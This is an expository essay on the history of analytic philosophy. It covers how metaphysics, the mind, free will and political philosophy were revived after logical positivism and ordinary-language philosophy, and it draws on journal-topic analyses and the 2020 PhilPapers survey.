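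Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher who sympathised with parts of verificationism, opposed this way of arguing. He told Williamson, whose doctoral thesis he was supervising, that they differed over whether philosophers may infer a theory from how well it explains things. Dummett thought that one must first establish which of the competing theories mean anything. Williamson objects that we would then have to establish that the argument we used to do so is itself meaningful, and so on without end. This is a good reason not to require every theory to be shown meaningful in advance, but it does not show that Lewis's possible worlds explain anything.

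Few philosophers now dispute that true identities between rigid designators are necessary, but there is still disagreement about essences and about what possible worlds are. Metaphysics had not stopped entirely before Kripke. *David Lewis, Donald C. Williams, and the History of Metaphysics* (2015) traces some of Lewis's ideas to Williams, an American who worked on fundamental ontology and the nature of time when positivism was at its height.

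### Minds, brains and consciousness

Around 1930 Carnap and others in the Vienna Circle proposed that statements about minds are really statements about what people do or would do. On this view, called logical behaviourism, there are no inner events whose relation to the brain anyone could investigate. Ryle reached a similar result by arguing that the dispute between materialists and idealists rests on a category mistake.

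U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, colleagues in Adelaide, challenged this consensus by arguing, in 1956 and 1959 respectively, that sensations are processes in the brain. The usual objection was that "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, since people can describe their pains without knowing anything about brains. Place replied that lightning is an electrical discharge although the word "lightning" does not mean that. Putnam also rejected the objection in a 1967 paper reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975). He argued that it would also prove that heat has nothing to do with the motion of molecules, because people can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules.

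Place and Smart thought that sensations merely happen to be brain processes. Kripke's proof that identities are necessary created a difficulty for them. If pain is a certain brain process, it is necessarily that process, yet it seems that either could occur without the other. It can likewise seem that Hesperus might not have been Phosphorus, but we can explain that impression, because a different planet could have looked just like Venus in the evening. Nothing could feel just like pain without being pain, so an identity theorist needs some other explanation. Philosophers have proposed several, and they still disagree about whether any succeeds.

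Putnam also attacked behaviourism directly in *Brains and Behavior*, a 1961 talk (published as Putnam 1965). He observed that nobody had carried out the promised translation of mental statements into statements about behaviour. By then most behaviourists claimed only that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some connection with behaviour, for example that people in pain normally wince or complain.

Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They dislike pain as much as we do and admit to it only in calm, pleasant voices. After millions of years their children are born sharing these beliefs, so not even infants cry. He then imagined "X-worlders", who suppress even their reports and pretend not to know what the word "pain" means. An X-worlder may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute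 and that screaming would disgrace his family. If this story is consistent, the statement that someone is in pain entails no statement about behaviour.

A behaviourist might say that X-worlders, who feel pain but never show it, are still disposed to scream because they would do so if they did not think it shameful. But this explanation relies on their beliefs and desires, which the behaviourist also has to translate into behaviour. Putnam thought that behaviourists had confused what we need in order to learn to talk about pain with what pain is. We could not have learned to talk about pain as we do if people had never winced or cried, but it does not follow that pain could not exist without such behaviour. Pain is different from the behaviour it usually causes, as a disease is different from its symptoms.

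He expected his opponents to call the story about X-worlders untestable and therefore nonsense. He replied that their brains might distinguish them from people who never feel pain, even though their behaviour would not. If scientists detected waves from human brains and found a simple way to decode them into the person's unspoken thoughts, and the same method turned waves from X-worlders into coherent English complaints about pain, chance would be a very poor explanation. Scientists similarly infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, without heating any cadmium there. Further evidence could overturn the conclusion, for instance if a second kind of wave revealed that the X-worlders were producing the first to fool us.

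Putnam thus answered the verificationist objection by its own standards. Some of his opponents changed their minds. Putnam reports that Strawson, who had accepted in *Individuals* that mind and behaviour are connected in meaning, no longer did. Psychologists were meanwhile abandoning their own form of behaviourism for theories about how the mind processes information.

Debate about consciousness took longer to return. Thomas Nagel asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat, and argued that no description of a bat's brain or behaviour would tell us. According to *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, the subject became less of a taboo among neuroscientists during the 1990s, when brain scanners also gave them better ways to study healthy people. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would identify the basis of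 consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*. ScienceAlert mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain.

The evidence behind that concession came from the Cogitate Consortium, which brought supporters of two rival theories together with neutral researchers. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and places that network mainly towards the back of the brain. Both sides agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the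 data.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reported results from 256 people. Functional MRI was used for 120 of them and magnetic recordings of brain activity for 102, and the other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers compared task-relevant pictures with irrelevant ones to try to separate seeing a picture from using it in the task.

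| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about what a person sees? | Mainly at the back; adding prefrontal activity does not help to decode it | The prefrontal cortex carries it too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. Only the back clearly carried information about which way a face was turned. Adding prefrontal activity did not help. |
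| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Brief prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. |
| Which areas work in step? | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither prediction. Another measure found brief links between visual and prefrontal areas. |

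The missing burst of activity when a picture disappeared was a serious problem for workspace theory, because participants plainly noticed the change and the same prefrontal region responded strongly when a picture appeared. The main problem for integrated information theory was that activity in visual areas did not stay synchronized, although few of the electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They also pointed out that they had tested where each theory locates consciousness, not its mathematical or computational core, so supporters of either theory could change the location and keep the core.

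*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study's more important lesson is about what such measurements can establish. Other researchers plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, using a protocol that Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published.

A question is clearly genuine if both sides can agree on what would count against their views. But such a question is only part of what philosophers had asked. Someone could know exactly which brain activity accompanies the sight of a face and still wonder, as Nagel did, why it feels like anything. Carnap would have called this further question a pseudo-problem. Putnam's argument defeats behaviourism but does not show that this question has an answer.

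### Free will and the consequence argument

In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), Schlick called free will a pseudo-problem. He thought it arose because people confuse laws of nature, which describe what happens, with the laws of a state, which make citizens do things they may not want to do. On his view, people are free when nothing compels them, even if their choices have causes. Austin and Flew later defended related views by studying how people use the word "free".

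The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen revived the problem of free will with the consequence argument, which he presented in a 1975 article and in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens later. Nobody has a choice about what happened before there were people, or about what the laws are. If determinism is true, our actions follow from that distant past and the laws, so it seems that we have no choice about our actions either.

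Van Inwagen's most careful version relies on the logic of necessity that Quine had distrusted. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. The argument uses two rules:

- *Alpha*: from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about what is necessarily true.
- *Beta*: from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about whether an asteroid will hit the earth, or about whether everyone will die if it does, nobody has a choice about whether everyone will die.

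Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were people, let L be the laws of nature, and let A be any true statement about what someone does, such as "Smith signs the contract".

1. □((H ∧ L) → A), if determinism is true.
2. □(H → (L → A)), which restates step 1.
3. N(H → (L → A)), from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → A), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
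6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NA, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

None of these steps includes the claim that laws of nature compel anyone, so the argument does not make the mistake Schlick described. The steps also do not use the word "free," so the argument does not depend on whether we would call Smith free. An opponent has to reject one of its premises or rules.

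One traditional way to reject Beta was to say that Smith had a choice if he would have done otherwise had he chosen to. G. E. Moore had suggested this analysis in 1912, and it makes Beta invalid. But Austin had criticised such analyses in "Ifs and Cans" (1956). A golfer who misses a short putt may say that he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. Austin's attention to ordinary speech thus made this way of rejecting Beta harder to accept.

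In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), Lewis rejected step 6. Suppose that determinism is true and that Lewis leaves his hand on his desk. He held that he could have raised it, and that if he had, some event shortly beforehand would have violated the actual laws. This does not give him the power to break a law, because the violation would already have happened when he raised his hand. He would have that power if he could throw a stone faster than light, since his own act would then break a law or cause something that did.

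If having a choice about the laws requires only the modest ability, Lewis has that choice, and step 6 is false. If it requires the power to break a law, step 6 is true, but Beta fails when "choice" keeps the same meaning throughout. Van Inwagen's supporters reply that an ability a person could use only if the laws were different is worth little.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a fault in Beta. In their example, I could have tossed a coin but did not. I had no choice about the fact that it did not land heads, since I could not have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. By van Inwagen's two rules, I therefore had no choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails. But I did, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample in 2000 and changed his definition, so that I have a choice about something if I could have done anything that *might*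 have made it false. The new definition rescues Beta, but Lewis's objection to step 6 remains.

Van Inwagen made this change in the paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery". He believes that people have free will, but he cannot explain how a choice that nothing determines could be up to anyone. The dispute is unsettled, though the participants clearly share standards of argument, since they retract claims when someone finds a counterexample.

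By Chalmers's test, the dispute between van Inwagen and Lewis is not merely verbal. Even if they separated the two senses of "choice" and agreed that Lewis has the modest ability and lacks the extraordinary one, they could still disagree about whether a person with only the modest ability deserves blame or punishment. Ayer would consider this a difference in attitude rather than a question of fact, so whether the revived problem has a true answer depends partly on whether ethical questions do.

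### Ethics and political philosophy

T. D. Weldon, an Oxford philosopher, drew on both movements when he dismissed traditional political philosophy in *The Vocabulary of Politics* (1953). Neill, in *The Impact of Positivism*, identifies two main premises in Weldon's argument. One is that words such as "state" and "liberty" have changing uses and no essential meaning for philosophers to discover. The other is the positivists' test of meaning, and principles about how people ought to live together fail that test. Weldon concluded that the questions political philosophers traditionally asked were "wrongly posed". He did not think politics was just a matter of taste, since people can give reasons for secret ballots, but he denied that these were the kind of reasons Plato and his successors had wanted.

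In 1956 the Cambridge historian Peter Laslett wrote that "for the moment, anyway, political philosophy is dead", and he largely blamed logical positivism. He was introducing a collection that included an essay by Weldon. A review in The Spectator that year was unimpressed by the collection's warnings to philosophers. One passage mocked the Oxford philosopher H. W. B. Joseph for proving that Einstein was talking nonsense without being suspicious of how simple the proof was. The reviewer said the passage would accurately describe Weldon's book if Weldon replaced Joseph and political philosophers since Plato replaced Einstein.

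Most accounts say that the American philosopher John Rawls revived political philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, religion or aims in life. He argued that they would put equal basic liberties first, and would then allow inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefited the worst-off. He thought they would not simply maximise total happiness, because this might require sacrificing some people for others, and any of them could be among those sacrificed.

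Rawls mostly avoided the old objection. He thought logic and definitions were too slender a basis for a theory of justice, so he compared general principles with firm judgements about particular cases, such as that slavery is unjust, and adjusted each until they fitted. An emotivist can read the result as a way of making our attitudes consistent, without conceding that any of them is true. But Weldon had made the stronger claim that philosophers could offer no useful arguments about political principles. Neill notes that, for the British political theorist Brian Barry, much of the book's interest lay in its determined attempt to show that people could argue rationally, and at length, about competing values.

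Others dealt more directly with the claim that moral judgements cannot be true. According to Williamson, philosophers at Oxford in the 1970s applied the American philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of meaning to moral words. On this theory, "evil" applies to all and only evil things, just as "round" applies to all and only round things, and no further analysis is needed. This removed the suspicion that moral words must work differently from descriptive ones, although it could not show that anything is evil. Together with Geach's objection to emotivism and the failure of Ayer's criterion, this work left Weldon's dismissal with little support.

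Neill thinks the story of political philosophy's death and rebirth is mistaken. Karl Popper argued for an open society partly on the ground that knowledge grows only where people can criticise one another's theories, and Isaiah Berlin and H. L. A. Hart wrote about liberty and rights in the 1950s. All three argued about values, though their arguments were narrower in scope than Rawls's. Raymond Geuss disputes the rebirth. In a preface excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Geuss on political philosophy, Rawls, and the circumstances of philosophy* (2014), he writes that serious political philosophy was gradually pushed to the margins between 1970 and 1981, the years of its supposed revival.

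In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued against his Harvard colleague John Rawls that a distribution is just if people acquired what they own by fair means, however unequal the outcome. Philosophers still defend both Rawls's view and Nozick's.

Philosophical objections were only one reason people had lost interest in such arguments. Neill points out that after the Second World War the welfare state seemed to be solving the main political problems without help from philosophers. When politicians later challenged the welfare state, its lack of a philosophical defence mattered more. A government has to decide whether to tax the rich more heavily, and someone who says that no observation could show which choice is right still has to decide how to vote. The need to decide is enough to keep people debating the question, even if Ayer was right that no answer to it is true.

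## How large the decline was and what caused it

Most accounts of how the two movements rose and fell come from philosophers who lived through the dispute and took a side in it. Researchers have recently checked these accounts by counting journal articles, and a large survey has measured philosophers' current views on many of the questions the movements dismissed.

### Verification in the journals

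Brian Weatherson's *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* (2022) analysed 32,183 English-language articles from twelve leading journals, published from 1876 to 2013. A computer program identified groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. Weatherson set the number of groups, called topics, at 90, and the program estimated the probability that each article belonged to each topic. The program used only the word counts in each article, so Weatherson had to decide what each topic was about and name it.

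One topic, with keywords such as "verification", "Ayer", "factual" and "meaningless", was largest in 1950, at 4.5% of articles, according to the part of the book called *Logic and Mathematics*. Weatherson's notes on this topic, *Verification*, add that many of the articles discuss problems for the verification principle. A typical example is Robert Brown and John Watling's "Amending the Verification Principle" (1951). Philosophers writing in these journals thus paid most attention to verificationism when it was already in trouble. The topic was long past its peak by 1967, when John Passmore wrote in *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that logical positivism was "dead, or as dead as a philosophical movement ever becomes".

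Weatherson found no marked fall in articles on metaphysics or the mind during positivism's heyday, though there should have been one if positivism had driven metaphysics out of the journals. He suggests that he may have missed the rise of positivism because he looked only at English-language work, and the Vienna Circle wrote mainly in German. But Malaterre, Chartier and Pulizzotto (2018), in *What Is This Thing Called Philosophy of Science?*, analysed the journal *Philosophy of Science* from its first issue in 1934 and did find the rise and fall of logical positivism, along with "the permanence of metaphysical questions".

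Metaphysics therefore seems to have declined less before its later revival than many accounts suggest. The answers philosophers favoured changed more. Idealism dominated the journals before the First World War, and Weatherson traces how realism went from a fringe view to the mainstream one in metaphysics.

### Finding the ordinary-language articles

Ordinary-language philosophy is harder to measure. Weatherson gave that name to the largest of his 90 topics, but his notes explain that the topic reflects a style as much as a subject. Its keywords include "ask", "certainly", "really", "surely" and "perhaps". Its highest share came in 1884, 27 years before Austin was born, and it was still one of the largest topics in 2013. Two of the articles that fit it best are jokes: a parody of a famous proof that God exists, and instructions for making the world's smallest electronic brain out of a coin.

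Another topic, *Meaning and Use*, is a better guide. Its keywords include "Wittgenstein", "Ryle" and "usage", and more of its articles date from 1961 than from any other year. But the topic also includes articles that merely discuss words, such as one about the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's comparison of language with chess.

In 2023 J. D. Porter and Nat Hansen used Weatherson's model to find articles that they then read for themselves. They began with articles that standard histories treat as classics of the movement or of the case against it. Every article has 90 probabilities, one for each topic, which Porter and Hansen treated as its coordinates in a space of 90 dimensions. The distance between articles *a* and *b* is then

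√((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₉₀ − *b*₉₀)²).

If we compare articles on the "ordinary language" topic alone, the nearest to Ryle's "Use, Usage, and Meaning" is Gellner's essay on theory in social anthropology. If we compare them on all 90 topics, the ten nearest are all about how words are used and why this matters to philosophy.

Porter and Hansen listed the 50 nearest neighbours of each classic and read every article that appeared on at least two lists. They kept those that practised, discussed or criticised ordinary-language philosophy, added them to the starting set, and repeated the process. They stopped after three rounds, the last of which had 977 candidates. With articles from an earlier search, this gave them 402 articles, about one in eighty of those in the collection. The number per year rose steeply after the Second World War, was highest from 1950 to 1965, and had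 dropped sharply by the early 1970s.

This confirms the usual story about when the movement flourished, but it measures attention rather than agreement, because articles by critics count as much as articles by supporters. The collection contains no books, so it leaves out *Philosophical Investigations* and *The Concept of Mind*, two of the movement's most influential works. It also omits the journal *Inquiry*, which published the debate between Mates and Cavell.

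Porter and Hansen also found a "new wave" in this century. Part of it is contextualism about knowledge, the view that what counts as "knowing" varies with the situation. A woman may count as knowing that she has hands when talking to her doctor, but not when discussing scepticism. Keith DeRose, a leading contextualist, bases this view on what people say outside philosophy and has called his approach a form of ordinary-language philosophy.

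The other part consists of experiments on how people use words. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will affect the environment but not caring. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

The search that began with the classics missed these newer articles because philosophers' vocabulary had changed. Porter and Hansen had to choose a second set of starting articles themselves, so the size they report for the new wave depends on their judgement of what continues the old movement. In one clear case, the argument over whether Moore misused "know" disappeared from these journals in the mid-1960s and resumed in 2009, when Allan Hazlett used Grice's theory against Malcolm.

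### The 2020 survey

In October 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers Survey. They were either permanent or tenure-track staff in six mainly English-speaking countries or philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Respondents could accept or lean towards one or more of the listed views, or choose another response, including that a question was too unclear to answer or that there was no fact of the matter.

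| Question | Accept or lean towards | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism: 59.2%. Yes, and it is not: 18.8%. No: 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Is there a God? | No: 66.9%. Yes: 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 51.9%. No: 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No: 41.9%. Yes: 38.4% | 19.7% |
| Is the difference between past, present and future an objective feature of time? | No: 38.2%. Yes: 27.2% | 36.2% |

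The last column also includes people who were undecided or preferred an unlisted view, so it gives only an upper limit on how many thought a question unclear or without a factual answer. For free will, that limit is about one in nine. At most 14% of respondents could have agreed with Ayer that the question of God's existence has no factual content. On whether philosophy should be naturalistic, a separate count shows that about 9.5% called the question too unclear to answer.

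The survey can also miss people who sympathise with the old dismissals. Schlick, who thought that caused choices could be free, would probably have chosen the most popular answer about free will while insisting that the problem was a confusion. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that the listed answers often overlapped or left out reasonable views. Philosophers who thought the questions confused may also have been less willing to answer them.

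PhilPapers' *Survey Results* provides more direct evidence, from a question about what is at stake when philosophers ask what exists. "Heavyweight realism", roughly the view that such questions have substantial, objective answers, was favoured by 38.6%. Another 28.1% favoured deflationary realism, on which the answers are easier to find or depend more on how we speak, and 11.9% favoured anti-realism. Only 704 people gave an opinion, but fewer than half of them took metaphysics entirely at face value.

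Respondents were less divided about consciousness. Chalmers calls the question of why brain activity comes with experience the "hard problem", and 62.4% agreed that there is such a problem, while 29.8% did not. Few philosophers, then, refuse to answer the traditional questions, but many are still suspicious of some of them.

### Why positivism lost ground

The arguments against the verification principle were probably the main cause of the decline. Ayer and Hempel had defended the principle for years and had no obvious reason to make concessions later except that the objections were good. A change of taste alone would also not explain why so many articles proposing repairs to the principle appeared around 1950.

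Quine's attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction may have mattered less than its fame suggests. In the survey, 62.5% accepted the distinction, which the positivists needed, and 25.8% rejected it, yet hardly any philosophers have returned to positivism. This fits the view that the failure to find a workable test of meaning did more damage to positivism.

The historian George Reisch offers a political explanation in *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* (2005). When members of the Vienna Circle came to the United States in the 1930s, they brought a movement for the unity of science that had social aims and allies on the left. After the war, such politics became dangerous. In 1949 the philosopher Sidney Hook pressed Carnap to withdraw his support for a peace conference that Hook regarded as a Communist front. The FBI later investigated Carnap and Philipp Frank, a physicist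 from the Circle who was teaching at Harvard. Reisch argues that philosophers of science retreated from public life into technical work.

Political pressure helps to explain why the American movement no longer resembled the one that had organised popular lectures in Vienna, although the death in 1945 of Neurath, its chief organiser, also contributed. The pressure does not explain why verificationism failed, since Berlin had refuted Ayer's first formula in Britain before the war. If anything, it should have helped the search for a criterion, because adjusting a definition of "meaningful" was technical work that nobody could call subversive.

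### Why ordinary-language philosophy lost ground

Critics of the Oxford philosophers often complained that their work was trivial. In "The Cult of 'Common Usage'" (1953), Russell told a story about a policeman who wants "a word" with a college servant because she did nothing while a professor went "mental". She replies that the professor had been going on "something chronic". Russell pointed out that these uses of the words are common but do not appear in the journal *Mind*. He concluded that the philosophers who praised common usage meant the usage of people with exactly their own amount of education.

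Ryle replied in an article published the same year. He argued that a usage is a custom, which may be local or out of date, and that studying customs is a job for philologists. The *use* of a word is the way to employ it correctly, and a word, like a tool, can be used well or badly. This distinction answers Russell's point about the policeman, but it makes it harder to explain how philosophers find out what the correct use is, a question Mates soon raised.

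C. H. Whiteley questioned whether the distinctions in everyday speech are worth so much attention. A language can have two words for one thing because of its history. English has "napkin" and "serviette", and the choice between them depends more on the speaker than on the object. Austin's "mistake" and "accident" likewise came into English from different sources. His example of the two donkeys shows that these words mark a real difference, but he could not assume this about every pair. In 1966 C. G. New observed that Austin did not always use "mistake" in line with his own account of its meaning.

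The quarrel reached the newspapers in 1959, when Gellner published *Words and Things*, with an introduction by Russell. Gellner argued that the movement treated facts about how people speak as if they were rules about how to think. He also accused its members of evasion, because they attacked traditional philosophy boldly but denied having any doctrine when challenged. Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, refused to have the book reviewed because he considered it abusive. Russell protested in a letter to *The Times*, and Ryle replied that the book contained about a hundred accusations of dishonesty against identifiable teachers. The correspondence went on for weeks.

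Michael Dummett disliked Austin's approach, but he objected that Gellner had lumped together people who disagreed with one another, and that Wittgenstein's later philosophy was quite distinct from the Oxford movement. Gellner could reply that these distinctions left critics with nothing definite to refute. Austin answered the charge of triviality in "Pretending" (1958), where he wrote that he was not sure importance is important, but that truth is.

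The affair did not cause an immediate collapse, since the number of ordinary-language articles stayed high until about 1965. But new ideas take time to affect what journals publish. Weatherson found that work following up Kripke's and Putnam's ideas of the early 1970s hardly appeared in journals until a decade or more later. A fall that began in the mid-1960s therefore probably had causes several years older. The timing is equally consistent with the influence of Gellner's book and with that of the objections that Watkins, Mates, Geach and Grice published between 1957 and 1961.

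The timing fits some other explanations less well. Grice left Oxford in 1967, after the decline had begun, and his full theory of conversation first appeared in print in 1975, after it had ended. The theory may have had more effect on later philosophy. Contextualists and their critics now argue about whether a remark such as "She doesn't know that" is false or only misleading, so even philosophers who have revived arguments from usage accept that Grice's distinction matters. This is good evidence that the criticism had force and did not simply coincide with a change of fashion.

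Austin's death in 1960, at the age of 48, fits the timing of the decline. It removed the movement's most inventive member and ended the Saturday morning meetings at which he had led discussions of usage. But the movement declined while other members still held influential posts. Ryle edited *Mind* until 1971, Strawson held a senior chair at Oxford until 1987, and Malcolm taught until 1978 at Cornell, the home of *The Philosophical Review*.

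A later comparison is the death of Gareth Evans, a leading young philosopher of language at Oxford, who died in 1980 at 34. Williamson recalls that detailed work in formal semantics then dropped off at Oxford but continued more strongly elsewhere. Losing a leader can weaken a subject at one university, but it does not normally end the subject everywhere.

Formal semantics, which uses the methods of modern logic to work out what sentences mean, gave philosophers interested in language something else to do. Its central requirement is that the meaning of a whole sentence should follow from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. In 1967 Donald Davidson showed what this could achieve with sentences about actions. "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom" implies that Jones buttered the toast. Davidson explained this by treating the sentence as a statement about an event *e*:

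∃*e*(Buttering(*e*, Jones, the toast) ∧ In(*e*, the bathroom))

Davidson analysed "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom" as meaning that there was an event that was a buttering of the toast by Jones and that it took place in the bathroom. Dropping the second half leaves the claim that Jones buttered the toast, so the implication is a matter of elementary logic. The same analysis works for "at midnight" and "with a knife", and for sentences that nobody has uttered before. Austin had noticed many subtle facts about how adverbs work but offered no system that explained such inferences. According to Williamson, this is partly why Oxford philosophers of language barely mentioned him by 1973. They still took many examples from the ordinary-language philosophers, whose observations became data for the new theories.

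Weatherson's figures support this account. Growing interest in Wittgenstein's approach to language took space from other parts of philosophy. When that interest fell, as *Philosophy of Language* shows, philosophers moved to other work on language, which afterwards made up about a tenth of all articles. But Davidson's and Kripke's main contributions came too late to have started the decline, and do more to explain why the older approach did not recover.

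Peter Hacker, one of Wittgenstein's leading defenders, blames the decline on the growing influence of American universities, where Quine had persuaded many people that philosophy is continuous with science, and on a wider "scientism", the belief that science can answer every real question. Williamson agrees that Quine's naturalism helps to explain why Wittgenstein was always less influential in North America than in Europe. He also thinks work on the mind looked different once psychologists had given up behaviourism.

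However, admiration for science cannot explain the metaphysics that followed. In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis argues that objects are spread out in time as well as in space, a view that many people associate with relativity, without mentioning Einstein. Quine's own authority also faded. Williamson recalls that in the 1970s philosophers stopped fearing Quine's attacks on the idea of meaning, as his behaviourist assumptions fell into disrepute.

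Some of the change looks like fashion. The plain words that Weatherson's program associated with the ordinary-language style declined at about the same time as the movement, though objections to the paradigm case argument gave philosophers no reason to use words like "ask" less often. "Ask" was most common in 1961, at 635 occurrences per million words, "tell" in 1963 and "try" in 1964. The frequency of all three then fell steeply.

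Wittgenstein's standing also depended partly on deference. Williamson remembers that in the 1970s even philosophers who did not follow Wittgenstein were wary of saying outright that he was wrong, because others would at once accuse them of misreading him. In about 1994 Susan Hurley read a paper against the private language argument to a group of leading Oxford philosophers. Those over about fifty did not seriously consider that the argument might be fundamentally flawed, though they did not explain how it worked. The younger ones were more sympathetic to her objections.

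## The case that the dismissals were partly right

Some of the questions that the two movements rejected were not revived when the movements declined. Physicists still specify a reference frame when they ask whether two distant events are simultaneous, and few philosophers now ask what sense-data are like. Some philosophers also defend versions of the wider attack on metaphysics, usually without the verification principle.

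### Simultaneity and sense-data

The positivists' favourite model was Einstein's treatment of time. In *Relativity*, Einstein (1920) imagines lightning striking a railway embankment at two distant places, A and B, and asks what it means to say that the two flashes happened at the same time. He holds that a physicist has no concept of simultaneity until he has some way to find out whether it applies, though a reader might think that the meaning is clear and only the measurement needs thought.

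Einstein proposed a test for whether flashes at two places, A and B, are simultaneous. An observer stands at M, halfway between them, with mirrors that let her see both places at once. If the light from both flashes reaches her together, the flashes were simultaneous. The test requires that light take the same time to travel from A to M as from B to M. Nobody could check this without already having a way to compare times at different places, so Einstein stipulated it instead of treating it as a hypothesis.

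Now suppose that a long train is moving along the embankment from A towards B, and that the flashes are simultaneous by the observer's test. A passenger sits midway between the two points on the train where the lightning strikes. She is moving towards the light from B and away from the light from A, so she sees the flash at B first. If she applies the same test with the train as her standard of rest, she must conclude that B was struck first. Her verdict is correct relative to the train and the observer's is correct relative to the embankment, so the question of which flash *really* came first has no answer.

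As in James's squirrel dispute, people can answer the question only after separating two meanings. But nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word "simultaneous", because it depends on light having the same measured speed for the passengers as for people on the embankment. Sound does not behave this way, so passengers who timed the thunder could correct for the train's motion through the air and agree with the people outside. If light had been like sound, physicists could have made a similar correction and kept a single time for everyone.

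An opponent can still maintain that one standard of rest is the true one, although no experiment reveals which. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz believed something like this. Most physicists reject the view because it adds nothing to their predictions, which is a weaker objection than calling it meaningless. The view might even become useful. Bohm's theory, in which measuring one particle instantly affects another, seems to require a fact about which distant events happen at the same instant, and Bell thought that a return to Lorentz's view deserved consideration for this reason. Even within Einstein's theory, according to *Concepts of Simultaneity from Antiquity to Einstein and Beyond*, people still dispute whether distant simultaneity is a fact or a convention.

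Sense-data lost support for philosophical reasons, not because of physics. One reason was Austin's objections to the argument from illusion. Another was that philosophers found a different way to describe misleading experiences. An experience can represent a stick as bent when nothing bent is there, just as a novel can describe a detective who does not exist, so we do not need a bent sense-datum to explain how the stick looks.

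Several questions about perception lapse if there are no sense-data. Moore had asked whether the sense-datum he saw when he looked at his hand was part of the hand's surface. Others asked whether someone who glances at a speckled hen has a sense-datum with a definite number of speckles, even if she cannot tell how many. The critics disposed of the sense-datum theory and the puzzles it created, but philosophers still disagree about how perception puts people in touch with the world.

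### Carnap on whether there are numbers

Carnap hoped to dispose of a much larger group of questions. His *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) defined a linguistic framework as a system of rules for talking about some kind of thing. The framework for numbers includes numerals, the word "number", letters such as *n* that stand for any number, and the usual rules of arithmetic. Whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred is an *internal* question, which a mathematician can answer by a proof using the framework's rules.

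"Are there numbers?" is easy to answer as an internal question. Five is a number, so there are numbers. Philosophers who write about the existence of numbers would say they are asking whether numbers are real independently of our decision to talk this way. Carnap called this an *external* question. He could not think of any evidence that both a believer in numbers and an opponent would accept as relevant, so he proposed to treat their question as a pseudo-question until they agreed on some.

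Carnap thought they might really be facing the practical question of whether to adopt the framework. For example, every measurement of position gives a rational number, a ratio of whole numbers, so physicists could use only rational numbers for positions without contradicting any measurement. But they would have to give up ordinary geometry, in which a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, which is not rational. Physicists use the real numbers because this makes their work simpler. Carnap held that this choice can be more or less useful, but not true or false.

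This position is more cautious than Carnap's earlier attack on Heidegger. He left his opponents a way to give their question a meaning, and he warned that dogmatic bans on forms of language had held up science. The position is still very broad, because he applied it to properties, points in space and time, and even the whole world of physical things.

In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology* (1951), Quine replied that the distinction depends on notation. If we reserve the letter *n* for numbers, "Is there an *n*?" covers everything *n* can stand for, and the answer is trivial. But we can also use one letter, *x*, for everything. "Is there an *x* that is a number?" then has the same form as "Is there an *x* that is a black swan?" Mathematicians switch between these notations for convenience, and Quine did not think anything important could depend on which one they used.

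Quine regarded his doubts about the analytic-synthetic distinction as more basic. Without that distinction, there is no sharp line between adopting a language and accepting a theory. He agreed that deciding whether there are numbers means choosing a convenient scheme for science, but only if we say the same of every scientific hypothesis.

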